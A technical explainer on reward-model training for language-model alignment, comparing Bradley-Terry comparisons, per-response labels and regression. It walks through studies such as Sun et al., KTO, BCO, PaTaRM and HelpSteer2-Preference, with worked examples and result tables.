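When all responses to a prompt face the same pool of opponents, split labels rank them correctly given unlimited data. Developers have a limited number of noisy comparisons, so they also need to know which method learns more from them. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 training runs. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) is a shorter account, published at the machine learning conference ICLR.

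### Why the right order might be enough

Sun and colleagues consider it enough for a reward model to give the better of any two responses the higher reward, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing function of the true reward has this property. They also prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward plus a constant as the number of comparisons grows, and they don't claim that the Bradley-Terry model fails.

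Nobody observes the true order, so the paper measures agreement with annotators instead. It assumes that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap in reward is larger. Under this assumption, a reward model that agrees with the annotators often enough must also agree with the true order.

This guarantee is too weak for realistic data. Even a perfect reward model disagrees with annotators whenever they make a mistake. If they mislabel 5% of comparisons, the theorem guarantees the right order for at most 11% of pairs, while guessing would get 50% right. The guarantee beats guessing only if fewer than 1.6% of the labels are wrong.

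A second argument connects order consistency to split labels. A classifier that labels the winner 1 and the loser 0 has ranked the pair correctly, so its chance of ranking a pair wrongly is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. This bound is also loose. Suppose annotators never make mistakes and opponents are random. The best classifier predicts 1 for every response above the median, and it mislabels a quarter of winners and a quarter of losers. The bound on the ranking error is then one half, although ranking by the classifier's scores would get every pair right.

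### The experiment

The theory therefore doesn't show which method works better in practice. Sun and colleagues compared them as follows:

1. They took three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and fine-tuned a copy of each on answers from GPT-4, which made six.
2. Each model wrote ten responses to every training prompt. The prompts came from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, with about 42,000 in each.
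3. Existing reward models, known as golden reward models, replaced human annotators. If two responses had golden rewards that differed by Δ, the simulated annotator picked the better one with probability sigmoid(kΔ). Raising k from 0.5 to 10 cut the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%.
4. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 of these comparisons.
5. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, the trained reward model chose the best of 500 responses, and the golden reward model scored its choice.

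Each reward model's input was an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that Gemma 2B computed from a prompt and response. The first model was a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second was the same network trained on split labels. The third was trained on split labels with LightGBM, a standard algorithm that combines many decision trees.

### Results at different noise levels

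In the main comparison, k was 1 and 28–30% of labels were wrong. The split-label classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry model on both datasets, and at this noise level they did so with every amount of training data tested. Sun and colleagues also reported that split labels generally did better on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

The order changed when the labels were more accurate.

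| k | Wrong labels, harmlessness | Wrong labels, helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Split labels generally better |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Split labels generally better |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Split labels generally better |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley-Terry better or equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley-Terry better or equal |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley-Terry better or equal |

According to the paper's main text, Bradley-Terry was clearly ahead only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. It reports the scores only in charts, so the exact size of either method's lead is hard to determine.

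Human annotators probably fall between 14% and 28%, a range the experiment didn't cover. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about 27% of the time. If each annotator independently goes against the majority view of a pair with probability e, two annotators disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). An average disagreement of 27% then means that e averages 16% if all pairs are equally hard, or 27% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method would have done better with annotators like these.

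### What could explain the advantage

Annotators who choose the better response with probability sigmoid(kΔ) follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with each golden reward multiplied by k. The Bradley-Terry reward models were therefore based on the correct assumption about the annotators, but they still performed worse when the labels were noisy. Their disadvantage must come from how they learned from limited data.

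Sun and colleagues suggest that split labels set an easier target because a response's win rate averages over its opponents, and so varies less than the probabilities of individual matchups. But a target that varies less isn't necessarily easier to learn. If every response had a win rate of 50%, the target wouldn't vary at all, and the classifier would have nothing useful to learn. The difficulty depends on how large the differences in the target are relative to the noise in the labels, which the variance argument leaves out.

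The training settings may also explain the gap. Both neural networks used one default configuration at every noise level, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning would very likely improve performance. The only listed protection against overfitting was stopping training early when progress stalled. A Bradley-Terry network tuned for noisy labels might have closed the gap.

The choice of LightGBM is a less likely explanation. The two split-label classifiers picked a response above the median about equally often, and both generally did so more often than the Bradley-Terry reward model.

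The experiment also didn't test the main weakness of split labels, which is that they can misrank responses when some face stronger opponents than others. In the standard setup, both responses in a pair were random samples from the same language model, so all responses to a prompt had opponents from the same pool.

The evaluation used only best-of-N, because reinforcement learning would have required fine-tuning a language model for each run. Split labels distort the size of the gaps between rewards, but best-of-N ignores that size. The evaluation also used a small network trained on fixed embeddings as the reward model, while developers usually fine-tune a whole language model.

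### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This improved all three kinds of reward model, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. For example, if the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve and k times their standard deviation is 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 77.8%.

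To test the explanation, the researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt by golden reward. When they paired the two middle responses, training on ordinary same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models of little use, and comparing across prompts helped substantially. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps close to those of the middle pairs, so ordinary preference data may often have the same problem.

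The golden reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can easily compare responses to different prompts. People may find it much harder to decide whether a poem is better than a tax explanation, and the experiment didn't include human annotators.

### KTO

The size of a reward matters when a developer trains a language model directly on split labels. Two methods from 2024 do this by combining DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), with one label per response.

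Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced the first, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Jung and colleagues summarise its loss. If z is the reference point and r the reward, each response has a value:

- approved: sigmoid(r − z)
- not approved: sigmoid(z − r)

To get the loss, KTO subtracts this value from 1 and multiplies the result by a weight that can differ between approved and disapproved responses. To estimate z, KTO takes other responses from the same training batch, treats them as answers to the current prompt, and averages log(π/π_ref) over them. If the average is negative, KTO sets z to zero.

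The KTO loss uses the probability itself, while the split-label loss uses its logarithm, so surprising labels affect the two losses differently. Suppose an approved response has a reward 4 below the reference point. With a weight of 1, the gradient on its reward has a magnitude of 0.018 under KTO and 0.98 under split labels. The label therefore has little effect under KTO, which helps if the label is a mistake and slows learning if it is correct.

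### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues proposed the second method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which keeps the logarithm and makes two corrections to the split loss.

The first is the reward shift, which tightens the split loss as an upper bound on the DPO loss. All DPO rewards start at zero, because the model in training begins as a copy of the reference model. As training proceeds, both rewards in a pair can drift in the same direction, which loosens the bound. BCO therefore subtracts a number δ from every reward:

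loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − δ) − log sigmoid(δ − r_loser)

Subtracting δ from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the split loss is still an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. If the winning response has a reward of 5 and the losing response has a reward of 3, raising δ from 0 to 4 lowers the split loss from 3.06 to 0.63 and makes the gradients on the two rewards equal in size.

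Separate labels don't show which responses form a pair, so BCO can't calculate a midpoint for each pair. Instead, it uses a single value, δ, which is the average of the mean reward for approved responses and the mean reward for disapproved ones, and updates it during training. Because δ is the same for every prompt, the bound remains loose for prompts whose rewards are unusually high or low.

The researchers tested the shift on pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback with two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, and used GPT-4 to judge the trained models' responses. On HH-RLHF, KTO improved on the starting model only about half as much as DPO did. The plain split loss also did worse than DPO, but adding the shift clearly improved it on both datasets and with both models. The shifted version beat DPO in two of the four combinations: StableLM on HH-RLHF and Mistral on UltraFeedback. Training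 a language model on recoded pairs can therefore work about as well as DPO, provided the developer corrects for the drift in rewards.

### Approvals and disapprovals from different prompts

BCO's second correction is for feedback that users give one response at a time. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most approvals come from writing prompts and most disapprovals from coding prompts. A classifier can then predict many labels from the prompt alone, without learning what makes a response good.

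BCO therefore gives each disapproved response a weight equal to the odds that its prompt came from the approved set. With equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals, a type of prompt four times as common among approvals gets a weight of 4, and one four times as common among disapprovals gets 1/4. This weighting gives the disapproved responses the same mix of prompts as the approved ones. A small text-embedding model and a group of eight logistic regressions estimate the odds. Recoded forced choices don't need this correction, because each comparison contributes one winner and one loser for the same prompt.

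Jung and colleagues tested BCO's weights by taking many of the approved responses from one kind of task and many of the disapproved responses from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both approved and disapproved responses, KTO and the unweighted version of BCO performed worse than the starting model on the task that supplied the extra disapproved responses, while full BCO performed better than the starting model.

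Another experiment used UltraFeedback's scores to imitate user feedback. It took one chatbot's responses at a time and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as approval and anything lower as disapproval. DPO couldn't use these data, because each prompt had only one response. Across three chatbots and two base models, BCO beat its unweighted version in all six combinations, while KTO failed to improve StableLM in two.

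For StableLM trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses, the paper reports how often each version beat GPT-3.5-Turbo itself.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain split loss | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With prompt weights | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

Replacing the eight logistic regressions with one lowered BCO's win rate to 14.6%. The paper's text gives different figures for this comparison, 25.1% and 21.6%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

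### Later alternatives

These 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards and compared split labels with plain versions of Bradley-Terry and DPO. Researchers have since found other ways to make reward models more robust. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced over-optimisation in Bradley-Terry reward models mainly to excessive variation in the size of the network's internal states, and added a regularisation method called BSR. They report that their 8-billion-parameter reward models improved on the previous best of that size by more than 5% on complex preference tasks.

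Developers with noisy comparisons now have options besides split labels and an unregularised Bradley-Terry model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that review each other's data, and reports gains of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench when 40% of labels are wrong, which is slightly more noise than in Sun and colleagues' hardest setting.

### Single-response judges trained on pairs

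Split labels also appeal to developers who want a judge that evaluates one response at a time. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge from pairs without recoding them. Their judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one response, writes criteria and an assessment, and then gives a score.

During training, the judge assesses each response in a pair several times. An assessment of the winner earns a reward if its score is above the loser's average, and an assessment of the loser earns one if its score is below the winner's average. For example, if the winner gets 6, 7 and 8 (average 7) and the loser gets 5, 5 and 8 (average 6), the winner's 7 and 8 and the loser's two 5s earn rewards, but the winner's 6 and the loser's 8 don't. A margin above 2 earns a reward of 1.4 instead of 1.2.

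Split labels would raise the score of every preferred response, however good the response it was compared with. In PaTaRM, the signal depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so adding 1 to all six scores would leave the rewards unchanged.

Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. They tested both methods on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses and has three levels of difficulty. They also used each reward model to choose the best of eight Qwen3-4B responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, and measured how often the chosen response beat one from GPT-4.1-nano.

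| Test | Bradley-Terry, 8B | PaTaRM, 8B | Bradley-Terry, 14B | PaTaRM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.3% | 84.3% | 89.9% | 87.2% |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 70.3% | 78.7% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.2% | 74.7% | 56.2% | 73.0% |
| Best of eight, AlpacaEval | 14.7% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 20.3% |

PaTaRM did better in 18 of 20 best-of-eight comparisons, which covered two response generators, two model sizes and five measures. PaTaRM's lead was much smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the responses, at most about one point on any measure.

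PaTaRM differs from the Bradley-Terry models in more than its training signal, because it writes out its reasoning and they output only a number. Without any reward training, the Qwen3 models scored 71.0% and 73.2% on RM-Bench, slightly more than the Bradley-Terry models built from them. Some of PaTaRM's advantage therefore probably comes from keeping the language model's ability to reason in words.

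The researchers then flipped some of the training labels at random. With 10–20% flipped, PaTaRM's best RewardBench score was higher than with clean labels, while the Bradley-Terry model's best score fell. With 50% flipped, the Bradley-Terry model dropped to chance, while PaTaRM's score fell at first but then recovered. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM's recovery must have come from what the language model had learned in earlier training, which included fine-tuning on individual assessments built from preference pairs.

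## When annotators label each response, is it better to train on the labels or on pairs?

In some datasets, annotators judge each response separately with a thumbs-up, a pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5. A developer can train a reward model to predict these labels, or can pair responses that received different labels, treat the higher-rated one as the winner, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairs never contain more information than the labels, and usually contain less. They can still produce a better reward model if most of the lost information is about the annotator or the prompt rather than the responses.

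A third option is to ask annotators for comparisons as well. People who see two responses side by side may notice differences they missed when rating each one separately.

### Strict and lenient annotators

Suppose an annotator of average strictness would approve of response A with a logit of 1 and of response B with a logit of 0. Half the annotators are strict, which lowers both logits by 2, and half are lenient, which raises both by 2. Each annotator labels both responses, and the two labels are independent for any one annotator.

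| | Strict annotators | Lenient annotators | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of A | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Approve of B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Approve of both | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Approve of A only | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Approve of B only | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Approve of neither | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

A reward model trained on the pooled labels, without annotator identities, learns approval probabilities of 0.61 and 0.50. The gap between their logits is 0.45, less than half the true gap of 1. The gap shrinks because both groups' approval probabilities are near the flat ends of the sigmoid curve, where a difference of 1 in the logit changes the probability only slightly, and averaging the probabilities doesn't undo this.

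The pooled labels are also positively dependent. Annotators approve of both responses 44% of the time, whereas independent labels with the same approval rates would give 31%.

Pairing each annotator's two labels recovers the true gap of 1 between A and B. Before rounding, annotators approve of only A 2.72 times as often as only B, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. As in the Rasch model, strictness cancels out among pairs in which the annotator approves of just one response, so the result holds for any mixture of strict and lenient annotators.

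Both labels must come from the same annotator. If the developer pairs one person's label for A with another person's label for B, A alone is approved in 31% of pairs and B alone in 19%, and the log odds fall back to 0.45.

When the same mixture of annotators labels every response, pooling their labels shrinks the gaps between responses but keeps their order. Assigning annotators unevenly can reverse the order. If only strict annotators label A, the better response, and only lenient ones label B, the approval rates are 27% and 88%, and a model trained on the labels learns to prefer B. Pairing labels from the same annotator gives no order for A and B, because no annotator labelled both.

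Training on the labels while estimating each annotator's leniency along with the rewards works poorly when each annotator labels only a few responses. With two labels per person, the best-fitting leniency for anyone who approved of both or neither is infinite, so their labels don't affect the estimated reward gap, d. For the others, the best-fitting leniency places the two logits symmetrically around zero, so the model predicts that A is the approved response with probability sigmoid(d/2). Matching the observed share of 73% requires d = 2, twice the true value. More annotators don't help, because each one adds another leniency to estimate.

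### Random pairing

Yang and Ma designed random pairing for this problem, with test-takers in place of annotators. The method fits a Bradley-Terry model only to pairs of responses that the same person labelled differently. With n annotators and m responses, this model has m parameters, compared with n + m for the Rasch model, because it doesn't estimate each annotator's strictness.

Ten labelled responses can form 45 pairs, but random pairing uses each label at most once, so it yields at most five. Using all 45 would make the comparisons dependent, since one unusual label would affect nine of them. To recover some of the lost information, Yang and Ma repeat the procedure with new random pairings and average the results, which reduces the error in practice.

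With high probability, the largest error in any item's value is provably at most a constant times √(log(n)/(np)), where n is the number of people and p is the probability that a given person labels a given item. Each item gets np labels on average, so quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the error. No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the spread of the values. Each person needs to label only about two items on average, but each item needs many labels.

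Chatbot datasets rarely have many labels per response, so a reward model learns from the labels on similar responses. It can be trained on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. But both responses in a pair must be rated by the same user, so this method doesn't work for many thumbs-up datasets, where each user rates only one response.

### How much information pairing discards

In the example, 76% of annotators give the two responses matching labels, and pairing discards all of those labels. The loss is often smaller than this suggests. We can calculate it for annotators who are all equally strict, so that both methods estimate the same gap. If n annotators label both A and B, the large-sample variances of the estimated gap are:

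- from labels: 1/(n p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1/(n p_B(1 − p_B))
- from discordant pairs: 1/(n D s(1 − s))

Here D is the probability of a discordant pair and s is A's share of discordant pairs. Dividing the second variance by the first gives

1 + (p_A − p_B)² / [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]

If the approval probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, pairing needs 10% more judgments than using the labels directly to reach the same precision, even though it discards the 56% of pairs whose labels match. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, pairing needs 4.6 times as many judgments, because nearly every pair whose labels differ favours A and the estimate depends on the few that favour B.

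The calculation covers only the gap between the two responses, but pairing also discards the overall level of approval, which a developer needs to decide whether either response is acceptable.

### Prompts that raise or lower every score

A prompt can distort labels in the same way as an annotator. Suppose ratings are lower for hard prompts and rise by one point for each extra hundred words of explanation. An easy prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, rated 8 and 9. A hard prompt has responses of 500 and 600 words, rated 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to all four ratings falls by 1.35 points per hundred words, so a reward model whose only input is length would favour short responses. Comparing responses to the same prompt gives the correct slope, a rise of one point per hundred words.

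Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this problem for numerical ratings. A developer has N_x prompts and N_a rated responses to each, for a total of N = N_x × N_a ratings. The average rating of response y to prompt x has two parts:

f(x, y) + b(x)

The reward model can represent f, which depends on the response. The term b depends only on the prompt and can take any form, so the reward model may be unable to represent it. Since b is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't affect which response is best.

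The paper compares two ways of fitting a reward model g:

- Value regression (VR) minimises the average of (g(x, y) − rating)².
- Value difference regression (VDR) takes every pair of responses to the same prompt and minimises the average squared error in the predicted difference between their ratings.

With 512 responses to a prompt, VDR covers 130,816 pairs, but a developer can compute the same loss without processing each pair, by subtracting the prompt's average error from each response's error and then squaring. VDR is therefore equivalent to ordinary regression with a separate free intercept for every prompt. With squared errors, these intercepts don't distort the fitted differences the way the annotators' leniencies did in the binary example.

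### The bounds for a finite set of reward models

Lee and colleagues measure the error in a reward model's scores after subtracting each prompt's average score. If the data cover the relevant responses, a small value of this error also limits the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best one.

They first consider a developer choosing among K candidate reward models. Let F be the largest score that any candidate can give, R the largest possible rating, σ² the variance of the noise in the ratings, and ε the smallest average squared error that any candidate achieves against the true average ratings. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors, the errors are at most

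VR: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/N_x + σ²/N] log(K/δ)

VDR: [F²/N_x + (σ² + FR)/N] log(K/δ)

VR's bound contains ε, which doesn't shrink with more data. It can be large even when one of the candidates represents f perfectly, because the candidates may be unable to represent b. VDR's bound has no ε term. It also divides FR by the total number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so with eight responses per prompt the FR term is an eighth as large. This helps most when ratings vary far more between prompts than within them. Both bounds keep a term in F²/N_x, since rating more responses to old prompts provides little information about new ones.

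Upper bounds alone can't show that VR does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case in which VR chooses worse responses with high probability even when there are many prompts, while the chance that VDR makes any mistake falls exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

### Why neither method always wins

The comparison is closer for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of d known features. With enough prompts, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

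VR: ε + d[ε_x/N_x + ε_z/N_x² + (ε_a + σ²)/N + R²α₀²/N²]

VDR: d_C[σ²/N + R²α_C²/N²]

The quantity ε_x measures how much the misfit varies between prompts, ε_a measures how much it varies within prompts, and ε_z measures its worst case. All three are zero if the model can represent the ratings exactly. The dimension d_C is the number of independent directions in which features vary among responses to one prompt, so it is at most d. The ratio α₀ measures how extreme the most unusual features of single responses are compared with typical ones, and α_C measures the same for differences between responses.

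VDR avoids a bias that VR keeps when the reward model can't represent b. If the model can represent the ratings exactly, the bias disappears and VR may need less data. Lee and colleagues give an example with one prompt and one feature, which equals 2 for a fraction p of responses and 1 for the rest. Every rating helps VR estimate the feature's weight, but VDR learns only from pairs in which the feature differs, which are rare when p is small. At p = 0.01, α₀ is 2.0 and α_C is 7.1.

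A second example favours VDR. One feature is present in only a fraction p of prompts and is the same for all responses to a prompt, while another is +1 or −1 at random for each response. VR has to estimate the weight of the rare prompt feature, but in VDR that feature cancels. At p = 0.01, α₀ is 7.1 and α_C is 1.4. These numbers affect only the terms in 1/N², so they matter most for small datasets.

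A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt showed the trade-off. Most responses to a prompt had the same value of the only feature that mattered, and the researchers varied how often the opposite value appeared. Without a prompt-only term, VR had lower regret than VDR in all eight simulated problems whenever the opposite value appeared. When 2% of responses had the opposite value, VDR had lower regret once the prompt-only term was large enough.

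### The experiment with language-model responses

Lee and colleagues then collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They represented each response by 3,072 numbers from the language model's final layer and trained linear reward models on these numbers. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. They trained on 800 prompts and tested on the other 200.

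With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, VDR had significantly lower average regret for all three sources of ratings. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage.

Human datasets seldom have close to 64 rated responses to one prompt, so this result applies more directly to developers who use AI judges. It also concerns squared errors on numerical ratings. The paper leaves for future work whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate test on mathematical reasoning, though, a version of VDR trained on binary preferences gave more correct final answers than VR.

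### When only one kind of feedback is informative

Labels and comparisons can differ much more than this. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study how to estimate an unknown parameter θ that determines both which samples appear and how good they are. A label records whether a sample's quality exceeds a threshold, and a comparison records which of two samples is better. Both are noise-free.

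In one of their examples, labels are informative and comparisons aren't. Samples x follow an exponential distribution with density θe^(−θx), and quality is the logarithm of this density, log θ − θx. The smaller of two samples is better whatever the value of θ, so comparisons provide no information about θ. The cut-off between good and bad samples depends on θ, so labels help to estimate θ.

Jourdan and Flammarion show that the reverse can happen too. Suppose that annotators like responses close to some unknown ideal length, but their threshold for a positive label is low enough that every response passes. The labels then give no information about the ideal length. But if annotators prefer a 200-word response to a 100-word one, the ideal must be longer than 150 words, and further comparisons can narrow it down.

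Pairing helps when the threshold is unknown. If one sample is labelled good and another bad, the first must have higher quality wherever the threshold lies. For Gaussian and Laplace distributions, Jourdan and Flammarion prove that using pairs of oppositely labelled samples gives an estimation error that shrinks roughly as 1/n with n samples, compared with 1/√n for estimates from the samples alone. The faster rate requires that a given sample always get the same label. If the labels are noisy and follow a sigmoid, the error shrinks as 1/√n again, so developers who use human annotators have little reason to expect the faster rate.

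### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

The theory so far assumes a comparison is derived from two labels, but people who compare responses directly may use different standards. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators judge 500 pairs of chatbot responses in both ways. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better response in each pair or declared them equal.

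The result implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison in only 40.6% of pairs. In 14.2%, the two methods picked opposite winners. In most of the remaining 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Ratings produced more ties (40.8% against 30.9%) because two responses of slightly different quality can get the same score.

Much of this disagreement may be ordinary noise. The researchers measured how often one person's comparisons matched the verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time, so switching from comparisons to ratings caused roughly as much disagreement as switching annotators. In some cases the annotators did apply different criteria, with those comparing two responses preferring the denser one and those rating it alone marking it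 down for density.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found closer agreement between ratings and preferences. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which of the two was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Because annotators gave their ratings first, they could make their comparisons consistent with them. The researchers also removed outliers by averaging the three most similar preferences for each pair.

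Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Pairs built from the ratings would miss these preferences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs performed relatively poorly.

Annotators may agree more on single labels than on comparisons, particularly when the question is specific. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged generated videos on criteria such as physical plausibility and deformed subjects. They agreed on 77% of pass-or-fail labels and 55% of comparisons. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for labels and 0.35 for comparisons.

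Higher agreement between annotators doesn't necessarily mean more information. Annotators who pass every video agree perfectly but give a reward model nothing to learn from. Comparing two videos of similar quality is hard, but it is the only way to find out which is slightly better.

### Training on ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues used their data to compare the two approaches with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. A regression model predicted the helpfulness score, and several Bradley-Terry models learned from the preferences. The scaled version multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

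loss = −m log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

The margin version instead subtracts m from the reward difference inside the sigmoid, so the loss stays high until the gap exceeds m.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
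| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry performed almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the annotations. Ordinary Bradley-Terry does not use the strength of each preference, while scores from 1 to 5 show how large the difference is. Training on the ratings first and then on the scaled preferences worked best, which fits the finding that ratings and preferences each contain information the other lacks. Extrapolating the change from the first model to the second raised the score to 94.1.

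*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with many more base models, and regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin. The near-tie at 70 billion parameters may therefore be unusual. The Bradley-Terry models in this study were trained on binary preferences without preference strengths, so the result agrees with regression's lead over ordinary Bradley-Terry in the table. The preference data also leave out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, whereas ratings can include them.

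For video, however, training on pairs worked better. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired 108,000 videos from 12 generators into 182,000 comparisons. Professional annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, and also scored each video from 1 to 5. A Bradley-Terry model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the comparisons, was more accurate than a regression model trained on the scores for every amount of training data tested. They attribute this to pairs with equal scores, in which annotators could still see subtle differences.

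The test may favour the Bradley-Terry model if accuracy means predicting new comparisons, which is what that model was trained to do. Bansal and colleagues found such an effect with chatbots. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the rating-trained model to 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the improvement was 4.3 percentage points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the rating-trained model. A developer who evaluates only by comparison could therefore overestimate the benefit of training on comparisons.

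### Building pairs across prompts

Lian and colleagues collected pass-or-fail labels for 250,000 videos and turned them into preference pairs. They could pair any video that passed, as the winner, with any that failed, even if the two came from different prompts.

When pairs combine responses to different prompts, prompt effects no longer cancel. If hard prompts produce more failures, the reward model can predict many winners from the prompt alone. By the earlier result for separately drawn winners and losers, if both pools cover the whole dataset, the Bradley-Terry reward is the logit of the probability of passing, minus a constant that is the same for all prompts. A classifier trained on the labels has the same target, apart from that constant, so any advantage of training on pairs must come from how the network learns with limited data or from changes to the loss.

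Lian and colleagues did change the loss. They added pairs of two passing videos and treated them as ties:

loss = −½ log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) − ½ log sigmoid(r₂ − r₁)

The extra term treats pairs of passing videos as ties and is smallest when the two rewards are equal. It discourages the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores, which a video generator could learn to exploit. Failing videos were not paired as ties, since one failure can be much worse than another. Treating all passing videos as equally good also suppresses real differences among them.

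Their reward model predicted 78–80% of test pairs correctly for physical plausibility and deformity, while the best earlier model on each test set reached 67–72%. The earlier models differed from it in training data and design, so we can't attribute the improvement to pairing.

### Labels first, then pairs

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of training for image generation and editing. Its 9-billion-parameter model writes a checklist for each image, marks every item as met or not met, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The model was trained first on about 48,000 individually scored images, using assessments that a larger model produced and human experts corrected, and then on about 4,000 preference pairs.

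| Test | After labels | After pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, GenAI-T2I | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Image generation, MMRB2 | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| Image editing, MMRB2 | 53.0% | 58.2% |
| Image editing, EditReward-ERB | 67.8% | 71.3% |

The figures for image generation leave out pairs to which the model gave equal scores, about 12% on GenAI-T2I and 21% on MMRB2. Counting those ties as half right reduces the gains from the second stage to 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement over the original language model came from the labels, and some of the second-stage gain may come from the additional training rather than the use of pairs.

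Bai and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula for the second stage, and the scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. If the preferred image scores 8 and the other scores 6, the formula still gives a higher reward for scores of 9 and 5, although the order was already right. Training on labels discourages this drift because each label sets a target for the score.

Their replacement works much like PaTaRM, but an assessment gets a fixed reward if its score is on the correct side of the other image's average by more than a set margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of 0.05 and an opposing average of 0.60, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 for the preferred image get the same reward, and 0.62 gets none.

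The trained model still scores one image at a time. Bai and colleagues found that when the language model Qwen3.5-9B compared two images directly, swapping their order changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs. Separate scoring also takes fewer assessments in reinforcement learning, since a group of 24 images needs 24, while comparing every pair would need 276.

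## Can a fitted reward say whether a response is good enough?

Forced choices alone can't show whether a response is good enough. If annotators' choices follow the approval logits, the strong pair from earlier sections (approval probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B) and the weak pair (0.4 for A and 0.2 for B) produce the same data. A Bradley-Terry fit whose rewards average zero then gives A a reward of 0.49 and B a reward of −0.49 in both cases. Any threshold that accepts A in the strong pair also accepts it in the weak pair, where annotators reject it 60% of the time. Recoding the choices as split labels doesn't set a zero point either, since half the labels are always positive.

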